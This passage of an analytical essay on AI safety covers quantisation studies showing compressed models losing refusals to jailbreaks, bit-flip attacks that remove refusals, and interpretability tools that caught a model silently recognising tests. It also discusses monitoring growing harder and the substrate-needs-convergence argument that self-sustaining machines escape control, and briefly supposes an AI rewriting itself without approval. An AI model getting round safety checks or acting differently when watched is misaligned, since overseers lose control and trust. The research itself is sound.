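In another scenario, people design a new architecture. The transformer, which underlies today's language models, replaced networks that read text one token at a time. It lets information pass directly between distant tokens, so researchers needed new tools to trace that information. A later design called Mamba drops the transformer's explicit table of which tokens attend to which. Ali and colleagues showed in 2024 that Mamba's calculations are equivalent to a hidden version of that table, but they had to adapt the existing tools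 to use them. Farr and colleagues accept that such shifts have been minor so far. The Mamba case supports both sides, because the old tools needed changes, but researchers were able to make them.

AI systems could also do the designing, and one looking for cheaper ways to run a model might merge two steps that researchers used to inspect separately if the merged version scored just as well. The people in charge would see better results from a network they understood less. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that developers already use AI to speed up AI research. Competition adds pressure to accept designs that are harder to understand, since a company that rejects them may fall behind one that doesn't.

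In the most radical scenario, a system changes itself without anyone approving each change. For example, an agent might rewrite its memory system on Monday night and retrain part of its network on Tuesday. An inspection from Monday morning would then be out of date by Wednesday. Models have only a very weak form of this ability when they pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which leaves their weights unchanged. Developers would be making a similar kind of change themselves if they gradually moved control from the runtime into the model.

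Farr and colleagues add that a system under pressure to behave badly might come to do so in a way its inspectors are not monitoring. They do not estimate how likely any of this is. The smaller changes that developers make every day are easier to study, and compression is the best documented of these.

### What compression does to refusals

Quantising a model compresses it by storing its weights with fewer bits. A 4-bit format allows only 16 values, so a program divides the weights into small groups and gives each group its own scale. If the weights in one group run from −0.8 to 0.7, the program might allow only multiples of 0.1. A weight of 0.234 would become 0.2, an error of −0.034. The compressed model uses about a quarter of the memory and can run on a laptop. It usually performs almost as well, but often nobody checks whether it still refuses the same requests.

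*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether good performance is enough to show that a compressed model is safe. The study covered six models, the largest with about 7 billion weights, in up to nine formats each. Every version was given the same harmful requests and the same tests of writing quality. In ten of the 45 compressed versions, the refusal rate fell by 11 to 68 percentage points, while the main quality score fell by at most about 2 points and rose in five of them.

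For each format, the table shows the largest change in refusal rate, as judged by another AI model, and how many of the ten problem cases used it. Q4_K_M, AWQ and GPTQ are different methods of choosing the rounded values.

| Format | Versions tested | Largest change in refusals (points) | Problem cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 4 | 2.60 | 0 |
| 6-bit | 6 | 1.82 | 0 |
| 5-bit | 6 | 2.73 | 0 |
| 4-bit, Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.73 | 0 |
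| 4-bit, AWQ | 5 | 56.82 | 3 |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | 6 | 51.36 | 4 |
| 3-bit | 6 | 8.18 | 1 |
| 2-bit | 6 | 16.36 | 2 |

The number of bits isn't the whole explanation, because Q4_K_M did far less damage than AWQ or GPTQ. A second AI judge relabelled 11,470 of the answers, agreed with the first on about 90 per cent of them, and left all the most serious cases unchanged. The quality scores are less convincing. One of them rose by more than 8 points when Kadadekar compressed the smallest Llama model. Rounding is unlikely to have improved the model's writing, so the score is probably a crude measure of quality and an even worse substitute for a safety test.

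Other studies differ on the direction of the effect. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025) covered 66 compressed versions and found no method that was consistently safest. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression can strengthen or weaken a model's tendency to refuse.

### Why two 4-bit copies can behave differently

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, examined why rounding a model's weights can damage its refusals. The damage could depend only on the size of the rounding errors, since any change to the weights might disturb refusals, or it could depend on the errors' exact pattern. Kaya studied three models with 3 to 4 billion weights and fixed the main tests in advance.

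In one test, the experimenter supplied the opening words of a compliant answer to a harmful request, and the model had to continue. An AI judge found harmful content in 18.0 per cent of 562 cases for the original version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, and in 24.2 per cent for its 4-bit copy. Kaya also read a sample and estimated the increase at 19.4 percentage points, but with a wide margin of error, from 6 to 33. The other two models showed no significant change.

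In the other test, the models wrote their answers from the beginning in response to 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests to get round a model's safeguards. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8 per cent of them, against 45.0 per cent for the original. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5-3B, whose refusals had weakened in the first test, showed no significant change in this one. A researcher who ran only one of the tests would have missed one of the two effects.

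Kaya then made altered copies of the two affected models. Some contained the real rounding errors in shuffled order, and others contained random errors of the same size. Their results shifted in both directions, by as much as 7 points, but the average shift was close to zero. Copies with the sign of every real error reversed tended to shift the opposite way from the 4-bit copies, though neither shift was clear enough to count by itself. Doubling the errors made the original effects larger. The direction of the change therefore seems to depend on the particular rounding errors, not just the amount of rounding.

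This may be why audits disagree. Kadadekar found that GPTQ lowered the refusal rate of a 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model by about 21 points. In Kaya's jailbreak test, a GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B had a compliance rate 5.2 points lower than the original's. The two studies used different prompts and different software to make their copies, so both results could be right.

Many changes had little effect. Rounding in Kaya's 8-bit copies changed the wording of most answers, but no copy's refusal rate changed significantly. Kaya also ran the uncompressed models in a second program that does the network's calculations. Compliance differed by 2.5 and 0.8 points, neither significant. This comparison did not change the tools, memory or instructions around a model, so it does not settle what a new runtime would do.

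Both studies tested small models rather than the largest commercial systems. Still, their results show that a safety test of the original model does not establish that every copy is safe. Checking how well a copy predicts ordinary text would not be enough either. When Kaya added only half of the rounding errors to Llama, its predictions hardly changed, but its rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 percentage points.

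### An intact structure and a different behaviour

These studies also provide a small test of the two bets. In many chat models, refusal depends heavily on one direction in the activations, a combination of numbers that is strong when the model is about to refuse. Researchers can compare this direction before and after compression using cosine similarity, a score that equals 1 when the two directions are identical.

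Kadadekar found a similarity above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ copy examined, including those that had largely stopped refusing. The structure was therefore stable, but the similarity score did not predict which copies were dangerous. The score was perhaps the wrong thing to measure, because a direction can stay the same while the model uses it less.

Kaya measured how strongly each model used the direction. The 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B used it less than the original when the answer had a compliant opening, which fits its being more likely to continue. But it used the direction even less on the jailbreak prompts, where its behaviour did not change significantly. Across 15 versions of Qwen2.5-3B, the correlation between use of the direction and compliance was −0.44, which could easily be chance. Across 14 versions of Llama-3.2-3B, it was −0.54 and just reached the usual threshold for significance.

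So one of the best-known findings in interpretability still held after compression but predicted the effects of compression poorly. This makes it hard to certify a compressed model by examining this direction alone. The result is weak evidence about interpretability in general, because other tools examine far more of the network.

### Running the methods again

Engineers can reply that a finding about one system does not have to hold for the next, because they can rerun the method. Similarly, a doctor uses the same cuff to take each patient's blood pressure, rather than assuming that a new patient's reading will match the last one's.

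Recent tools support this reply. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that translates a model's activations into English. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation, and another learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. Better descriptions allow better reconstructions, so the two copies improve together. The researchers trained pairs for three Claude models and used one to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Both copies start from the model under study, so a new model needs a new pair, which takes time and computing power to train.

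Some methods need less preparation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used a model's own neurons to detect harmful text, without extra training or labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained for the job. Tools developed at one company can also work on another's models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved an Anthropic technique for reading the concepts in a model's middle layers, and released it with a demonstration on one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

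A new architecture may even make a network easier to understand. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* revisits InceptionV1, an early image network whose last layer seemed to consist almost entirely of unintelligible neurons. Designers later changed the architecture to help deep networks learn, and 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret, with the same network size and training data. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, but this example counts against the assumption that each new design will be harder to understand than the last.

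All of these tools still work on layered networks with neurons and activations, so they give much stronger evidence that methods survive a change of model than evidence about what would happen after a complete change of design. A system that kept rewriting itself would be even harder to inspect, because engineers would have to finish each inspection before the next change.

Behavioural tests avoid this problem, since a tester can ask any system that answers in text the same question. Kaya found both shifts without looking inside the models, and recommends comparing each compressed copy with its original. One participant in the discussion of *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* was "very surprised and impressed" by how well such black-box methods had come to work. But tests cover only the situations the tester thought to try, and a model that recognises a test may behave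 differently elsewhere.

### Where interpretability stands in December 2026

The field has itself moved away from the ambition that Farr and colleagues criticise. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues) reported that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and was working on particular safety problems instead. Anthropic's team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to aim at "fully understanding the mechanisms" of networks, but now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching bad behaviour as it happens and finding out afterwards what caused it.

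The MoSSAIC argument is less of a problem for interpretability when it is used to investigate a particular model. An investigator who wants to know why a model hid an error last week needs a tool that works on that model, and can use a different tool next year. The argument is a bigger problem for monitors, which have to keep working as developers update the system. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

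The update also weakens the engineers' reply about behavioural tests. Lindsey worries that reading a model's answers and written reasoning will reveal less as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops. Lindsey links the problem to models' growing ability rather than to a new chip or number format. Safety methods can therefore become less effective even if what the model runs on stays the same.

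### Does the argument need the hardware?

Farr and colleagues use "substrate" to mean much more than physical machinery. They provisionally define it as the programmable environment in which a system is implemented, and say that what counts as substrate depends on what one is studying. Across their scenarios, it can be a number format, an architecture, a set of tools or a second AI model. They extend the same reasoning to AI systems that work through companies and laws. This broad definition lets them connect problems that specialists usually treat separately, but it also makes the claim that "the substrate matters" very hard to disprove.

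None of the four scenarios requires a change of hardware. A model could acquire a notes file, a new architecture or the ability to retrain itself while running on the same chips. Conversely, when Anthropic moves Claude from Nvidia's chips to Google's, the weights and architecture remain the same, and tools that read activations should work much as before. The core of the argument is that safety findings depend on their context, and someone could accept this and still think that treating AI as bodiless is harmless.

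Farr and colleagues give examples in which the machinery matters. One is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, which can in principle run any program that a laptop can. But an engineer who had learned to debug a program on the grid would know little about debugging it on the laptop. They concede that software could convert the program from one to the other, but the engineer's understanding would not carry over. Interpretability tries to provide that same kind of understanding.

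*Aligned but Fragile* (2026) lists hardware faults, along with compression and random noise, among the ordinary disturbances that may weaken safety training. In 2024, Coalson and colleagues showed that deliberately changing fewer than 25 carefully chosen bits could remove a model's refusals. In 2025, Zahran and colleagues found that the danger depended on the number format. With the same limit of 25 bits, attacks on models in an 8-bit floating-point format succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time, while 4-bit models were almost as vulnerable as 16-bit ones. These results are weak evidence about accidental damage, because an attacker chooses the bits, but they do show that the safety of a set of weights can depend on how a machine stores them and how well it protects its memory.

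A model's hardware would matter much more if developers adopted the analogue devices that Hinton calls mortal. Now, engineers can test one copy of a model and expect an identical copy on another healthy machine to behave almost the same. Mortal devices could not run identical copies, so each device would need its own safety tests.

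## Could the needs of the hardware itself become a danger to people?

People make, power and repair the hardware that current AI systems run on. Forrest Landry, a philosopher and systems theorist, argues that if machines took over all of this work, they would gradually make the Earth suitable for hardware and deadly to living things. Supporters call this theory substrate-needs convergence. Remmelt Ellen, whom Landry mentored, has written several introductions to it. Will Petillo sets it out in nine steps in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), without taking a position on whether it is true.

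The theory works even if no AI wants to survive, because a kind of machine part that happens to last longer than others can become more common without any AI caring about it. Sahil expects AI to be bad at looking after its hardware.

### The argument in seven steps

Petillo's nine steps reduce to seven. The brackets show what kind of claim each one is.

1. A fully autonomous AI is learning machinery that keeps itself in existence without people, which includes making its own replacement parts. (Definition)
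2. Parts wear out, and no system can sense or predict everything that its actions will cause. (Observation)
3. The replacement parts, and the code that the system learns, differ from what came before. (Observation about today's factories and learning programs, extended to future ones)
4. Some of these differences help parts to last or multiply, so those parts become more common. (Observation in living things, conjecture for machines)
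5. Making and running hardware involves conditions that would kill living things. (Observation about factories, conjecture about the whole planet)
6. No controller can correct the harmful changes well enough to stop them from building up. (Conjecture)
7. The machinery eventually makes the Earth uninhabitable, whatever goals its designers gave it. (Conclusion, if the other steps are all true)

The definition excludes every existing AI system. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of posts on the theory, limits it to machines that form a fully self-sufficient ecosystem. Ellen (2023), in *The Control Problem*, counts a company or an economy as such a system if it no longer needs people to maintain any part of its production. A chatbot would not qualify, however intelligent it became, as long as people replaced its chips.

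To illustrate steps 2 to 4, suppose an autonomous system cools its computers with a million pumps. One per cent of them contain an additive that happens to prevent corrosion but also poisons groundwater. Every five years, the factories replace all the pumps with copies of those still working, and a pump with the additive is twice as likely to be working. The ratio of poisonous pumps to ordinary ones then doubles every five years, so after 35 years more than half of the pumps are poisonous, even though nothing in the system intended to poison the water.

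In *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'*, Ellen argues that a single AI in charge of everything would not be immune just because it had no rivals, because it would still be a population of parts, each storing different information. Cancer cells, for example, spread at the expense of other cells in the same body. Ellen also mentions toxoplasma, a parasite that makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats. When a cat eats the rat, the parasite continues its life cycle in the cat. The rat cannot stop the parasite, even though it is far more capable.

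### Do machines need a world that people cannot live in?

Ellen argues in *The convergent dynamic we missed* that the needs of hardware and of human bodies mostly do not overlap, using temperature as an example. Silicon melts at about 1,400 degrees Celsius, and finished chips compute most efficiently when very cold, while people need to stay near room temperature all their lives.

The contrast is real, but a furnace only has to be hot inside, and people already live in the same cities as chip factories. Ellen accepts that engineers can control temperature and pressure, but argues that the danger comes from countless subtler conditions that hardware would also need and that no controller could track. Ellen does not specify these conditions, so this part of the argument is hard to check.

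Petillo gives a more convincing reason for concern. Human industry damages the environment too, but people depend on it, so they have a lasting reason to limit the damage. If a factory poisons a river, the owner's family may have to drink from it. Self-sustaining machines would have no such reason to limit the damage unless someone designed one into them.

A commenter on *The Control Problem* suggested that machines could use the rest of the solar system instead of the Earth, or live alongside people to the benefit of both. Ellen compared the first suggestion to expecting an invasive species in Australia to decide to move to another island. Some machines might leave, but the ones that stayed would have the Earth's resources to themselves and would multiply.

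The commenter then asked why there are still cows in India. Most Hindus there have refused to eat beef for many generations, although the meat would be useful, so a powerful species can restrain itself for a long time. Another participant suggested that the explanation was economic, since a family with too little land for grazing can still keep a cow by letting it wander. If so, the custom may have lasted partly because it was useful to the people who kept it. Ellen thought comparisons with human society missed the point, because self-sufficient machines would not depend on people or cows. The commenter concluded that the theory's scenario is plausible but not logically necessary.

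### Can error correction stop the process?

Evolution needs variation, and machines can copy information much more reliably than cells. A commenter on *The convergent dynamic we missed* suggested that an AI could use checksums, short codes that reveal whether a file has changed. It could also run many copies of itself that inspect one another and switch off any that become corrupted.

Simple repetition shows how effective this can be. Suppose a stored bit has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. If the system keeps three copies and goes with the majority, the result is wrong only when at least two copies are wrong:

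3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

This is about 0.03 per cent, or one error in 3,400 instead of one in 100. With five copies, the error rate falls to about 0.001 per cent, and each further pair of copies reduces it roughly thirtyfold. Designers can therefore make copying errors as rare as they like, provided the copies fail independently. Voting would not correct the errors if a faulty power supply damaged all the copies at once.

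Ellen accepts that this works for stored bits but argues that most of the important variation arises elsewhere. A learning system takes in new information and changes its own code, and the same code can have different effects when the world around it changes. In the pump example, every copy of the design file may be perfect, but the problem is what the additive does to groundwater, which comparing copies would not reveal.

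Errors also get harder to define at higher levels. A flipped bit is wrong because it differs from the original, but a program's output has no original to compare it with. Ellen gives the example of a filter for the word "kill", which could refer to a murder, a film title or a vote against a bill. A trained network may contain a harmful response that appears only after a rare trigger. In a self-sustaining system, an error might arise from the way mines, refineries, power stations and data centres affect one another, even if each was working as designed.

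This is a good answer to the claim that coding could prevent all variation. But evolution also requires the variation to be passed on. Engineers could let a factory learn how to run its own equipment while building every new factory from a fixed, tested design, so that what one factory learned would not be passed to the next. Ellen argues that an AI this constrained could not adapt to a changing world, so it would never become fully autonomous. The system could instead change its designs slowly and test each change before copying it. Harmful changes would sometimes pass the tests, so the outcome would depend on how often they did and how fast they spread.

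### How much control is enough?

Ellen describes control as a loop with five stages. The controller detects what is happening, builds a model of it, simulates what will follow, compares the result with its goals, and acts to correct any difference. Each stage misses something, so the whole loop misses more than any one stage does. If each stage dealt successfully with 99 per cent of the harmful changes that reached it, the whole loop would deal with 0.99⁵, or about 95 per cent.

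That might be plenty. Suppose a harmful kind of part produces two copies of itself before it wears out, and the controller removes 95 per cent of the copies. Each part then leaves only 0.1 surviving copies on average, so the harmful kind dies out. Control succeeds as long as:

copies made × share that escape < 1

For the same reason, a vaccine can stop an epidemic without protecting everybody. New kinds of harmful part would keep appearing but would usually disappear before becoming common.

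Ellen's reply to this kind of reasoning is that inspection favours whatever the inspectors cannot see. If some copies are slightly harder to detect, more of them survive, and their own copies may be harder still to detect. Once more than half escape detection, a part that makes two copies of itself will spread. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in a similar way.

Ellen adds that a safeguard for people would burden the machines. The human immune system has lasted because it helps the bodies that have it. A system that removed useful machine parts because they were bad for people would be more like an immune system that killed healthy gut bacteria, and machines without it would do better. This is a serious problem for any safeguard meant to last for centuries. But selection can remove a safeguard only if machines without it get built and escape inspection, so whether the controller can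 keep up is still an open question.

Many critics think small mistakes need not build up. One commenter on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* observed that people run very complicated systems with few failures by adding backups and staying well within the systems' limits. A defender of the theory answered with the example of the Boeing 737 Max, which lost a door panel in flight even though two earlier crashes had led to closer supervision. The critic had already accepted that control can fail, as it did in this accident, but the accident does not show that failures must keep multiplying. Regulators afterwards grounded similar aircraft and had them inspected.

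Petillo asks whether the world is more like a gas or like three bodies orbiting one another. The random movements of a gas's molecules average out, so its pressure is easy to predict. With three orbiting bodies, a tiny measurement error can grow until the prediction is useless. Much of the world may be like the orbiting bodies, but a controller that keeps measuring does not need a perfect long-range forecast. Engineers send spacecraft to other planets by correcting their course along the way. Correction only works for things the controller measures, however, and Ellen (2025), in *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control*, points out that evolution acts through every physical effect of the machinery, whether or not a sensor detects it.

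Step 6 has to be true of every possible controller, and its supporters have not published a proof that persuades the critics. Petillo leaves the proof out, and commenters agreed that this step was the crux. When one asked for a link to a proof, Ellen replied that readers would first have to understand the overall shape of the argument, and compared it to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which also needed an unfamiliar language. In 2025, Ellen and Landry worked with the researcher Anders Sandberg and two others on how the resources needed for control grow as a system gets more complex. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* describes the project as a "first, exploratory step" and leaves open whether the growth is steady, exponential or sudden. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a summary of a dialogue by Landry, goes much further and concludes that lasting control from outside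 is "strictly impossible".

### Would a well-meaning AI prevent it?

If people can foresee this process, an AI that shared their goals should be able to foresee it too. The theory allows for such an AI at the start, since its conclusion is supposed to hold whatever goals the designers choose. The commenter who proposed checksums listed several ways the AI could avoid the danger. It could keep most of its machinery on uninhabited planets or switch to biological hardware. If nothing else worked, it could spend much less than 500 years putting the world on a better path and then shut itself down.

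Another critic compared the AI to a villager who has been bitten by a werewolf. The villager learns that at the next full moon he will turn into a monster and kill everyone he loves, but he can still act to protect them before then.

Ellen answers that these proposals assume what they need to prove, because they rely on an AI that stays aligned with human values. This is a fair reply to the plan for other planets, which would require the AI's goals to last indefinitely. It is weak against the shutdown plan, because the goals would need to last only until the AI acts. A defender in the werewolf discussion had a better answer, which was that the AI might also care about things other than people, and might pursue those instead of destroying itself if it decided that protecting people was impossible.

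The objection also assumes that something can decide for the whole system. If thousands of companies ran the machinery, one AI could shut down and leave the rest running. The possibility of foresight therefore counts against the claim that disaster is inevitable, but it is less reassuring about a competitive economy that became self-sustaining bit by bit. Landry and Ellen want people to use their own foresight and never build such a system.

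### Who keeps the machines running now?

Present hardware is nowhere near able to maintain itself. Nvidia designs its processors in the United States, and TSMC manufactures most of them in Taiwan, using machines that ASML builds in the Netherlands. These companies need mines, chemical plants and shipping firms, which employ people. Technicians install the finished processors in data centres and replace the ones that fail.

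Data centres also depend on people for power. The International Energy Agency estimates that they used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). That is an average of about 55 gigawatts. In November 2026, the agency projected that the total would double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The agency expects slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment to limit this growth.

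The forecast shows that hardware can compete with people for resources long before it can maintain itself. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, planned data centres would need far more power than the grids can now support. This rising demand does not suggest that AI is becoming more independent, because a data centre that uses twice as much electricity needs people to supply twice as much. People also still decide which of these projects to connect, and they can refuse.

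Robots may take over some of the maintenance. But replacing a failed chip is much easier than making one, and robot models still often fail when handling unfamiliar objects. A self-sustaining system would also have to repair the robots, the machines that make their parts, and everything else in the supply chain, back to the mines. Ellen does not expect anything like this in the next few years.

Completely automating the hardware supply chains may never be profitable. Ellen cites Igor Krawczuk's argument that it would cost too much. A company can lay off workers in a recession, but it cannot recover what it spent on idle machines. People also heal by themselves, find their own food and cope with unusual problems. For these reasons, Krawczuk expects companies to keep human workers while using AI to monitor them and weaken their bargaining power. Cheaper and more adaptable robots would weaken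 this argument, but the last few jobs could still be the hardest to automate.

### How long would it take?

Ellen expects extinction within "decades to centuries" of the arrival of self-sufficient machinery, and reports Landry's estimate of less than 500 years. Evolution took billions of years to produce people, but Ellen gives several reasons why machines would develop faster. They would start with abilities copied from people, share code in milliseconds, and build new hardware in weeks or months instead of growing up over decades. They would also begin in a world far from ideal for them, and so would have more reason to change it.

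The speed of copying greatly affects how long an advantage takes to spread. Ellen quotes a calculation by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, in which a gene with a 3 per cent advantage takes an average of 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. That would be 3,840 years for hardware with a new generation every five years, but 32 days for software with a new generation every hour, if it can spread in the same way. Ellen objects to the fixed 3 per cent because an advantage depends on circumstances. The gene variant that causes sickle-cell disease, for example, is an advantage where malaria is common and a disadvantage elsewhere. This objection makes any precise timescale less certain, including Landry's.

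Ellen supports a limit of a few centuries by pointing to the growth of energy use over the past thousand years. If that growth continued, waste heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years. This is a warning about exponential growth more than a forecast about AI. At 3 per cent a year, energy use would grow about 136,000-fold in 400 years, and this growth would have to continue even as the planet became too hot for people. Ellen leaves the calculation for autonomous AI to others and says that a workshop where Landry and Sandberg planned to work on it got sidetracked.

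### What would count as an early sign?

The argument would start to apply when machinery could replace all its own parts, power itself and pass on changes to its designs without human approval. A factory with no workers inside would not be enough if people still supplied its spare parts. Stronger signs would be robots that build and repair other robots of the same kind, chip factories that run for years without outside engineers, or a design process that automatically copies whatever has lasted longest, as in the example of the pumps.

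The clearest warning would be a safeguard that kept disappearing from automatically produced designs. Suppose a company's machines have a filter that protects a nearby river but uses 5 per cent of their power. If new designs repeatedly omitted the filter, even after engineers put it back and improved their inspections, this would support Ellen's claim that selection works against protections for people. If moderate inspection kept the filter in place over many generations of machines, that would support the critics.

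Researchers could try a small version of this with simulated machines or a robotic workshop. Selection can produce new behaviour in software. The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* describes virtual creatures that evolved intelligent behaviour without training data from people. Those creatures had no factories to run or hardware to replace, but researchers could add both to a simulation, along with a burdensome safeguard, and measure how much inspection it takes to preserve the safeguard.

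Such an experiment could refute the idea that any gap in control soon leads to disaster, but it could not show that a planet-wide system would be safe. Ellen argues that a closed simulation leaves out the open-ended physical world, where the most dangerous effects would arise. In *The Control Problem*, Ellen also rules out the most direct test, building the machinery and seeing whether people start dying.
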